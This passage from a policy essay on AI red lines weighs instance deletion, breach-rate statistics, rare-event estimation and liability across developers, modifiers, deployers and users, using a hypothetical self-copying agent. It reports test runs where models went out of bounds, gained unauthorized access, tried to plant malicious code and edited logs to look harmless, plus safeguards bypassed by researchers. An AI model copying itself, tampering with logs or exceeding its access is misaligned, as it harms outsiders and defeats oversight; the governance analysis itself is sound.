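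Deletion would hardly deter the other copies either. A prison sentence can influence people who hear about it, but the remaining copies would have no information about the deletion unless someone supplied it. Arbel and colleagues accept that a penalty can only influence an agent that learns of it while operating. Quayside could add a warning to every copy's instructions, but that would be a change to the system and might not work reliably. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder about scope restrained Mythos 5 much less often when it had been given a few steps earlier.

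Dissolving an A-corp would have a wider effect, because it would take money and permissions away from every instance inside it. But the weights would still exist, and another owner could register a new company the next day and run the same adapter.

Deleting an instance does work when the problem came from its history. Suppose the shipping company's copy read a malicious web page that told it to back itself up elsewhere, and saved that instruction in its private notes. Deleting the copy and its notes would remove the immediate cause, but the other thirty-nine copies would still be at risk if they read the same page.

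### A witness that cannot pay

It usually makes sense to gather evidence about an individual instance, but not to hold that instance answerable. Its log records what it read and did, and investigators can rerun the model from any point in it. They can also use the log to clear thirty-nine innocent copies. But the instance has no money unless someone gives it some, and it cannot compensate the stranger or repair the weights. A finding against the instance alone would also suit Quayside, which could blame a rogue copy and replace it within minutes.

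This view would be wrong about answerability if penalties on one instance reliably changed its behavior. That could happen with agents that run for years and have their own memories and budgets. The A-corp's inventors have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behavior as legal penalties change. The simulation is some evidence that models respond to penalties described to them, but for red lines we would need evidence from long tasks in which breaking the rule would help the agent succeed. Researchers could give separate agents with the same weights their own budgets, fine one of them for a breach, and see whether it then breaks the rule less often than the others. If it did, and the effect lasted, there would be a good case for penalizing that agent directly, though its owner should still pay for harm beyond its budget.

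The view could also be wrong about evidence. In the most serious AISI run, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a tribunal shouldn't trust a log that the instance can alter. When several copies share the work, as when agents from two firms do, the breach may not show in any single log, so the evidence would have to come from the whole group.

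## Whether one occurrence or a rate makes a breach

One copy's log can prove that the copy moved to a stranger's machine, but not how often the same model would do so again. With the same prompt, tools and instructions, the model might do only its repair work on ninety-nine nights and copy itself on the hundredth.

The variation arises because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, with the booking site failing, Quayside's model gives a 97 percent chance to a token that begins a restart command and 1 percent to one that begins a backup to another machine. The software will occasionally pick the second token, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes most of this randomness.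 But an agent's runs would still differ, because a server may answer more slowly one night or return a different error.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

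### An act or a rate

An instance either copied itself or it didn't, so one proven act is enough to establish a breach. The same is true of a firm. A restaurant that poisons one customer can't defend itself by pointing to the thousands it has fed safely, and Quayside can't defend itself by pointing to the nights when nothing went wrong.

Every run of every copy uses the same model, so "Marram's model copies itself" could mean that it has done so once or that it does so in 1 run out of 100. Only the rate helps predict future behavior. A rate applies to only one configuration, as does an accusation against a system.

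The wording of a rule can make the rate irrelevant. Under the Beijing statement, no system may be "able to" copy itself, so one occurrence is a breach because it proves the ability.

### The arithmetic of rare breaches

Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of a breach, and no run influences another. Then

chance of at least one breach in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and each of Quayside's forty copies does one run a night, the chance of a breach on a given night is 0.4 percent. Over a year, or 14,600 runs, it is 77 percent.

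The expected number of breaches is the number of runs multiplied by the probability of a breach in each run. At a rate of one breach per 10,000 runs, a service with a million runs a day would average 100 breaches a day.

A test that finds no breaches puts an upper limit on the breach rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a tester sees no breach in 300 runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which at a million runs a day would mean 10,000 breaches daily.

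| True rate | Expected breaches in a million runs | Chance of at least one | Clean runs needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Practically certain | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3 billion |

This many runs is feasible for short answers but not for long tasks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three million runs of ten hours would take one machine about 3,400 years.

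### Ten of 122 and six of 141,006

Britain's AISI found out-of-bounds actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 percent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported unauthorized access in 6 of the 141,006 runs in its first review, or about 0.004 percent. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, mostly because the two totals include different kinds of run.

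AISI's figure pools seven models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often and it had gone out of bounds at the same rate, the pooled rate would have been 11.5 percent, although no model had changed.

The other five models had no such runs in 44, which sounds reassuring. But the rule of three leaves rates of up to about 7 percent open, more than twice the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the five shared the runs equally, each had about nine, and a clean record over nine runs is compatible with a rate as high as 28 percent. (With so few runs the shortcut is inaccurate, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

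Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access. It did not say in how many of them Claude actually had access, and without access Claude could not have reached an outsider. The table includes one invented figure to show how much the missing number matters.

| Runs in the denominator | Runs with a breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 AISI runs | 10 | 1 in 12 |
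| Mythos 5's 43 AISI runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's 141,006 runs | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| The same, if only 1 percent had internet access (invented) | 6 | 1 in 235 |
| About 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The later search also covered non-cyber evaluations, training environments and other material. Anthropic had good reason to widen the search, because its first scan had missed an incident. But a company could also widen a search to make its incident rate look low, by adding millions of runs in which nothing could have gone wrong. For a rule about attacking outsiders, the right denominator is the number of runs in which the model could have reached an outsider.

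The numerator also depends on what is counted. AISI catalogued 19 actions but said they "were not separate incidents", because most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The rate is 16 per 100 runs if each action counts, 8 if each run containing such actions counts, and less than 1 if all the linked activity counts as one event. Similarly, Anthropic's six runs make three incidents, because four of them attacked the same company.

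A court awarding compensation should count the people harmed, however closely the acts were linked, but someone estimating a model's rate should count only independent runs. That excludes runs in which an agent used what an earlier agent had left behind, which AISI's published totals don't separate out.

Whether a model's decisions are independent also matters within a single run. In Anthropic's reruns, the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of backing off, the model would have a 68 percent chance of doing so within 200 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never back off. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

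### Forecasting breaches from small samples

Nobody can run millions of long tests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behavior from a few hundred or a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate the chance that each test prompt produces the forbidden output. They then look at how this chance grows among the worst prompts as the number of prompts increases.

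Their forecast relies on a pattern in how the worst prompt's chance of success grows with the number of prompts. If that chance is written as 1 in 10<sup>*k*</sup>, *k* shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 succeeds 1 time in 10,000 (*k* = 4) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000 (*k* = 3), *k* has shrunk by a quarter. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a *k* of 2.25, or about 1 in 178, and the worst in 100,000 should succeed about 1 time in 49. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values.

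When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. They also forecast how often a model would choose to move its own weights elsewhere, but they tested this only with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from giving an agent a command line.

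Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast but poor for deciding whether a system has breached a limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and the forecast were 1 in 30,000, the true rate could easily be above the limit. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send different kinds.

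Angell and colleagues estimate the rate for a single prompt. They alter a model's internal activity to make it more willing to do harm, draw answers from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance of the answer from the original model / chance of the answer from the unsafe version

Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of the 200 was 4,000 times more likely to come from that version than from the original. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Simply sampling the original would have taken 10 to 20 times as many answers for similar accuracy.

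The same experiments show how little can be learned from testing one prompt. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19 percent.

These estimators can also fail in a way that would favor a defendant. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes very unstable when the unsafe version rarely produces a failure that the original does produce. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) warns that existing methods can return a false zero for the rarest events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an unsafe version by repeatedly shifting sampling to half-written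 answers that seem to be heading toward the failure. A tribunal could use any of these methods to decide where to test harder, but it shouldn't acquit a model because an estimator returned zero.

### A pass mark of 90 percent

China already judges AI by a rate. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, set pass marks for services open to the public. A full national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), kept the main numbers and took effect on November 1, 2025.

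| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The provider has people check one sample of answers and software check another for risks ranging from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. At least 90 percent of the answers in each sample must pass. The 2025 standard puts that figure in its main text and the other numbers in a reference appendix. It applies the 90 percent to what the model writes before any other processing, so the rate measures the model, although the provider is responsible for meeting it.

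A service can therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and pass. The questions are about the listed risks, and most ordinary conversations aren't, so the standard is less lax than it sounds. In the AlienChat case, investigators sampled real chats and found that 29 percent were obscene. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would also reach 90 percent by chance on about one sample in six.

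Averaging across topics is the bigger weakness for a red line. The bank needs only 50 questions on obscenity and violence, so a random half of a 2,000-question bank might contain 25. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 percent by passing the rest. The 2024 document also urges caution about AI that might copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either. Its pass rates cover everyday content, for which a regulator can tolerate some failures.

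### One serious event or many small ones

Other rules apply after a single event, however rarely such events occur. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York has adopted the same definition.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through an eight-part test for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Their paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a working way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found the same gap in the countries it surveyed. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial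 firms, does require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

One of the ten incidents was Grok's generation of sexualized images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues say a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would rate 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the images even together did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm, because the descriptions don't fit humiliation or distress.

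Quayside could fall into the same gap without copying anything. If each of its forty copies read one customer password it didn't need, each case might be too small to report, even though one adapter caused them all. Grouping the cases by cause would turn forty minor incidents into one serious one, so any rate would be calculated from fewer events.

### Zero tolerance or a tolerated rate

Supporters of zero tolerance can point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for AI, including help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control. They think a trigger should come before any confirmed harm when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger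 and its results.

One argument for tolerating a nonzero rate is that no finite number of clean runs proves a rate of zero, so a rule that demands such proof would either ban every model or rely on people pretending to have it. The rule would also penalise services for being large. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a million runs a day can expect a breach every day, while one with a hundred runs a day can expect a breach about every 27 years. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* argues that people need numerical estimates to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

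But tolerating a certain rate of breaches can look like giving permission for them. If one run in 10 million breaches a red line, a system that runs a million times a day will produce about 36 breaches a year. That might be acceptable for a repair agent that restarts the wrong server, but it plainly isn't for a model that gives out a working recipe for a pathogen.

The two positions conflict less when one applies to the firm and the other to the model. The law can hold a firm liable for every grave act and still let the model stay in use if the rate of such acts is low enough. Zero tolerance is then a rule about liability. A tribunal can apply it to one proven act, and nobody has to prove that a model will never fail.

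### Testing a two-step rule

A treaty could combine the two, so that one proven act opens an inquiry and a measured rate determines what happens to the model. In Quayside's case, the log would open the inquiry. Quayside would disconnect the command line from all forty copies and hand over the configuration from that night, and examiners would rerun that configuration in a closed network. Suppose the limit for self-copying is 1 run in 1,000.

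A bad model would fail quickly. If Quayside's adapted version copies itself in 42 percent of runs under the shipping company's order, ten reruns would have a 99.6 percent chance of showing it at least once. Clearing a good model would take about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,750 runs if one of them was a breach. It seems fair to require more runs to clear a model than to fail one, provided the examiners fix the number beforehand. A model exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of 3,000 clean runs, so a company allowed twenty attempts would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least once.

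The result could also depend on which orders the examiners use as prompts. Quayside would want them to use typical orders, which may be mild. If the model copies itself only under orders like the shipping company's, and one customer in 500 writes such an order, the overall rate is 0.84 per 1,000 and the model passes, but if one customer in 400 does, the rate is 1.05 and the model fails. The examiners should therefore draw orders at random from Quayside's records and report the rate under the shipping company's order separately.

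A fixed limit on the breach rate would allow a large service too many breaches. At 1 in 1,000, Quayside's forty runs a night would produce a breach about every 25 nights, while a service with a million runs a day would produce 1,000 breaches a day. The limit should fall as use grows, but then testing alone can't verify it. To expect no more than one breach in ten years, even Quayside would need a rate below 1 in 146,000, which would take about 438,000 test runs without a breach to establish. A safeguard outside the model could reduce the rate further. If a network block stops all but 1 in 1,000 attempts, and it fails for reasons unrelated to the model, a model that attempts a breach once in 1,000 runs would succeed about once in a million runs.

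The second step doesn't work for weapons advice, because the person asking decides how many times to try. If a model gives a usable recipe once in 1,000 answers, someone who asks 5,000 times has a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one. For that kind of red line, a single verified recipe should be enough reason to take the model out of service until its developer fixes it. Self-copying that nobody asked for is different, because no one is repeating a request until it succeeds.

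The first step needs two adjustments. An inquiry should open when many small incidents share a cause, or the forty password readings would never start one. But a known fault should not start a new inquiry every time it recurs. If a service has a tolerated average of one minor breach a day, a day with one is unremarkable, but a day with five or more should happen by chance only about once in 270 days. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar trigger for continuing harms, based on an abnormal change in the rate.

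On the summer's figures, AISI's ten runs would lead to one inquiry, and Mythos 5 would exceed any plausible limit in the configuration AISI tested. Anthropic's six runs, a rate of 1 in 23,501, would pass easily unless the rule counted only runs with a working internet connection. The result would determine only whether the model could stay in use. The companies whose systems Claude entered would have the same claim for damage at either rate.

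## Charging the developer, modifier, deployer or user

A claim for damage needs a defendant with money, which a model, system or instance normally lacks. A firm has money, an address where a court can send an order, and staff who can retrain a model or cut off a tool. A firm also outlasts its products, so if Quayside replaced its adapter next week, charging the old one would achieve nothing, but Quayside would still owe the stranger for the damage.

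A complainant who names a firm still needs evidence about the weights, the prompt or the tools to show what went wrong. If several firms contributed, the complainant also has to decide which one to name.

### Rules for companies that spend a billion dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in detail for regulating companies instead of models or uses. They discuss duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as testing and disclosure, and much of their argument is about the faults of the alternatives.

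Rules aimed at models often use training compute to identify the dangerous ones. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it runs for longer. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. The same weights can be more capable when run with more computing power, which a training threshold does not measure.

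Training compute is also awkward to measure. Suppose a model's final training run takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer uses another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on runs that crash. The model is over the limit only if the crashed runs count. A legislature could base the trigger on dangerous behavior instead, but then a developer that looked for such behavior might bring itself under the law by finding it.

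Rules on use put the burden on people who often can't see the problem. A model may develop a tendency to deceive during training, and its users, who may be the ones it deceives, have little means of detecting it. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media.

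One proposal is to regulate AI developers somewhat as American law regulates banks, instead of approving each model as regulators approve a drug. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a financial product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank. AI is more like banking in this respect, because a developer's security, staff vetting and other models all affect how risky any one model is.

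The $1 billion threshold in their sample law counts spending on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned for the current one. The threshold could also apply to spending on computing power alone, or be met by either kind of spending. A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, whatever it called the models involved, so nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned model was new.

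That means the reporting duty applies without anyone having to decide whether two models are the same, but a finding of breach still requires that decision. If the charge is that Marram's model copied itself, the tribunal must still establish that the model was Marram's.

A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. If Marram spent $1.2 billion a year, it could set up three that spent $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, for example in banking and employment. They also expect such an attempt to be obvious, since only about five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

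Small firms with strong models are a harder problem. Quayside might spend $2 million a year on its adapter, far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest developers would not be enough, and say they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between states. They do recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

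Theft and publication also leave gaps. The law can require a covered company to guard its algorithms and vet its staff, but a thief abroad will ignore any duties attached to the stolen files. Rules for Marram will also have little effect once it publishes its weights. A spending threshold is therefore better for deciding who must test and disclose than for choosing a defendant, because the company that spent the most may have had the least to do with the breach.

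### How courts choose among the firms

Courts can choose between the developer, modifier, deployer and user by asking who controlled the harmful part, who should have foreseen the harm, who was careless, or whether the product was defective. Chinese courts have already applied these tests to generative AI.

Control was central to a copyright case in Shanghai's Jinshan district in November 2025. A user surnamed Li used an AI platform's tool to train a small adapter on more than twenty images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. Li then published the adapter on the platform, where other users could prompt it for pictures resembling Medusa. According to news reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement*, the court ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) but found the platform not liable,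 partly because the platform had taken no part in choosing the images or in training, publishing or using the adapter. The platform also had a complaints system and removed all the Medusa models promptly after receiving the lawsuit.

Li acted much as Quayside did, so the ruling somewhat supports charging the modifier. But removal after a complaint is a weak safeguard for a red line. The pictures of Medusa did limited harm before the takedown, whereas a single working recipe for a pathogen could cause a disaster.

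Another platform lost on similar facts in a 2024 case before the Hangzhou Internet Court, where the adapter produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court agreed that the platform had not infringed copyright directly but found it liable for contributing to the infringement, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. In reports collected by the OECD, Sha Li, a judge in the case, reasoned that adapters are so easy to make and reuse that the platform should have foreseen the infringement and taken more care.

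By that reasoning, Marram should foresee that somebody will give its model a command line, since this is common. Whether it should also foresee an adapter that causes self-copying depends on how easily fine-tuning makes its weights unsafe, which Marram could test before publishing them.

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered both fault and product defect in January 2026. A user had asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and told the user to sue in that court. The user sued and lost, and neither side appealed. Liang reports that the promise did not bind the company because an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent. The court also classed generative AI as a service, not a product, so strict liability for defective products did not apply.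 The user had to show that the company's own conduct was at fault, and a wrong answer was not enough to show this.

Under this test, the stranger could not rely on the log of that night alone, and would have to show what Quayside should have done differently, such as testing the adapter or limiting the passwords. But Liang adds that Chinese courts are strict about illegal content and pragmatic about accuracy. The courts would probably be less forgiving of a crossed red line than of a wrong address.

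### When nobody can find the mistake

Carelessness is hard to prove against an AI developer because most of the evidence is inside the company. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, argues that American courts should therefore keep negligence as the main basis for suing developers but add a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a new car's steering fails on its first drive, the buyer can often get to trial without identifying the faulty part. Similarly, the victim of an AI model could put a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance.

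The jury could still find for the developer, Marram, for instance because it had tested thoroughly for self-copying. In product cases the buyer also generally has to rule out later causes, such as a botched repair, and Marram would point to Quayside's adapter as one. The doctrine would therefore work best against a company that trains and runs its own model. If courts extended it to modifiers, it would also work well against Quayside, which made the last change to the weights.

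Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project clearly resembles a crime. But the British institute has found no harm from it, and a negligence claim normally requires an injury. Ramakrishnan would let people sue for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would allow more claims, but it would not cover an attack that failed completely. A red-line tribunal could still find a breach, because the rule forbids the act whether or not it does damage.

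Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, and so considers advance regulation urgently needed.

### Can a firm answer for its AI as an employer?

Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers were not careless themselves. If the same rule applied to AI agents, Quayside would have to pay for its copy's act however well it had tested the adapter.

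O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a tort (a civil wrong). This rule is hard to apply to AI, O'Keefe argues, because an AI currently has no legal duties to breach and so cannot commit a tort.

A court could ask instead whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, which O'Keefe calls the fictive approach. This works for breaking into a computer, which people also do, but not for a ban on self-copying, because a human cannot copy itself onto a server. O'Keefe generally prefers the "actual" approach, in which the law imposes duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them any rights. Under that approach, the copy itself would have committed a wrong, and Quayside would have to pay for it as an employer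 would for an employee's.

Neither approach is necessary if the legislature places the duty on the firm. A rule that deployers must prevent their systems from copying themselves applies to Quayside directly, so nobody has to decide what an AI can be guilty of. O'Keefe's argument matters more to a court that can apply only the existing rules on employers.

### Four parties and three standards

So far Quayside has been both modifier and deployer. Suppose instead that it only fine-tunes Marram's model and sells the result to an app maker called Tidewell. Tidewell adds the command line and the passwords, and the shipping company gives its order to keep the booking site online "whatever happens". A copy duplicates itself on the stranger's machine, and the stranger spends $1 million on cleaning up. All four contributed, but they differ in what they knew and how careful they were:

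- Marram ran the usual tests for self-copying before publishing the weights, found nothing alarming, and warned that fine-tuned versions would need new tests.
- Quayside ran no tests, although a few dozen runs would have revealed the problem.
- Tidewell saw a copy duplicate itself in a trial a month earlier and left the network connection open anyway.
- The shipping company knew nothing about any of this.

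Under strict liability, a party has to pay even if it was careful. Under negligence, it has to pay if it took less care than a reasonable party would have. A knowledge standard covers only those who knew the forbidden act was likely.

| Party | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marram, developer | Liable if the rule covers developers | Probably not liable | Not liable |
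| Quayside, modifier | Liable if the rule covers modifiers | Liable | Not liable |
| Tidewell, deployer | Liable if the rule covers deployers | Liable | Liable |
| Shipping company, user | Liable if the rule covers users | Probably not liable | Not liable |

Strict liability is the easiest standard for the stranger to meet, but the drafters have to decide whom it covers. If it covers everyone who contributed, Marram has to pay for faults in adapters it has never seen, and may well stop publishing weights. If it covers only deployers, Quayside has little reason to test unless Tidewell requires it in their contract.

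Under the knowledge standard, Quayside is better off for having run no tests, because testing would have revealed the danger and Quayside would then have been liable for selling the adapter anyway. Courts can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Quayside may never have thought of testing. Negligence fits these facts best, though the tribunal would have to decide how much testing is reasonable, and each party will bring its own experts on that question.

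Who is liable depends on which act is forbidden. If a user had spent a week coaxing a pathogen recipe out of Tidewell's app, that user would be liable under all three standards, provided the strict rule covered users. Tidewell might then be liable only for its weak filters.

A tribunal also has to divide the damages. Suppose they total $1 million, and it assigns 40 percent of the blame to Quayside and 60 percent to Tidewell, which is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the stranger recovers $400,000. If each owes the full amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability, Quayside pays $1 million and has a nearly worthless claim against Tidewell for $600,000. The second rule is harsh on Quayside but gives it a good reason to be careful about its customers.

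A red-line treaty could use all three standards for different purposes. The deployer would have to compensate victims even if no one proved it was at fault, since it chose the tools and is usually the easiest party to find. It could then recover part of the money from a careless modifier or developer. A prison sentence would require proof that the defendant acted knowingly.

### A company and a model under sanction

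In 2026 the US government imposed one sanction on Anthropic as a company and another on two of its models. Neither was a penalty for crossing a red line, but comparing them can show what each kind of sanction affects.

In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that buying AI goods or services from Anthropic created a supply-chain risk to national security, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) recounts. Anthropic had refused to relax contract terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, so it lost business for keeping its own red lines. On September 25, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

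The statute lets the department refuse contracts with a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier for the department's work. Because the determination named the supplier, it did not depend on any one version of Claude. The majority still relied partly on evidence about the models, noting that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. That evidence supports naming the company, because Anthropic could build the same restrictions into its next model.

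The legal position is still unsettled. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the department had sent a second letter under a different statute, which Anthropic challenged in California. In August, the federal court there found that this second designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

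The second sanction applied to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and did not affect its other models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

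The controls lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement on June 30 that the models no longer needed an export licence. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Some American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. The reported weakness was in those safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which a few vetted partners were using for defensive security work. Including Mythos 5 makes sense only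 if the government was concerned about what the shared model could do.

If so, the order may also have been too narrow. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and the order restricted neither. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but an order that names a model won't cover other models with the same ability unless it also describes that ability.

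Anthropic repaired the system by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The government also wanted commitments from the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

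| | Pentagon exclusion | Commerce Department controls |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Anthropic as a supplier | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Restricted | Use of Claude in the department's work | Access by foreign nationals |
| Other Claude models | Covered | Not covered |
| Effect on ordinary users | They could keep using Claude | They lost Fable 5 (Mythos 5 was never open to them) |
| Outcome | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | Withdrawn after 18 days |

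Both sanctions also affected companies that build on Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's contractors could not use Claude for the department's work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company that builds a controlled model into its own tools or agents might have to stop foreign staff from using them, even indirectly.

A tribunal dealing with self-copying would want its order to take effect as quickly as the June order did. Anthropic received that order at 5:21 p.m. and cut off access that night, because people reached the models through services it could close. Marram could not cut off access to weights it had already published. Quayside could take its own version offline within hours, but the tribunal's order should also forbid it to deploy a replacement until the replacement passes the same tests.

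## How the EU, California and China choose what they regulate

A tribunal can forbid Quayside from deploying a replacement only if a law covers Quayside. Three places already have working AI laws. The European Union sets separate duties for AI systems and for general-purpose models, California regulates the companies that train the largest models, and China mostly regulates services offered to the public. If an agent attacked an outsider, the three laws would assign responsibility to different firms, and in some versions of the case to no firm.

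### What the EU bans, and for whom

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting text. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own. Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the documents they reviewed, which contained 83 definitions of systems and related terms, compared with 43 for models.

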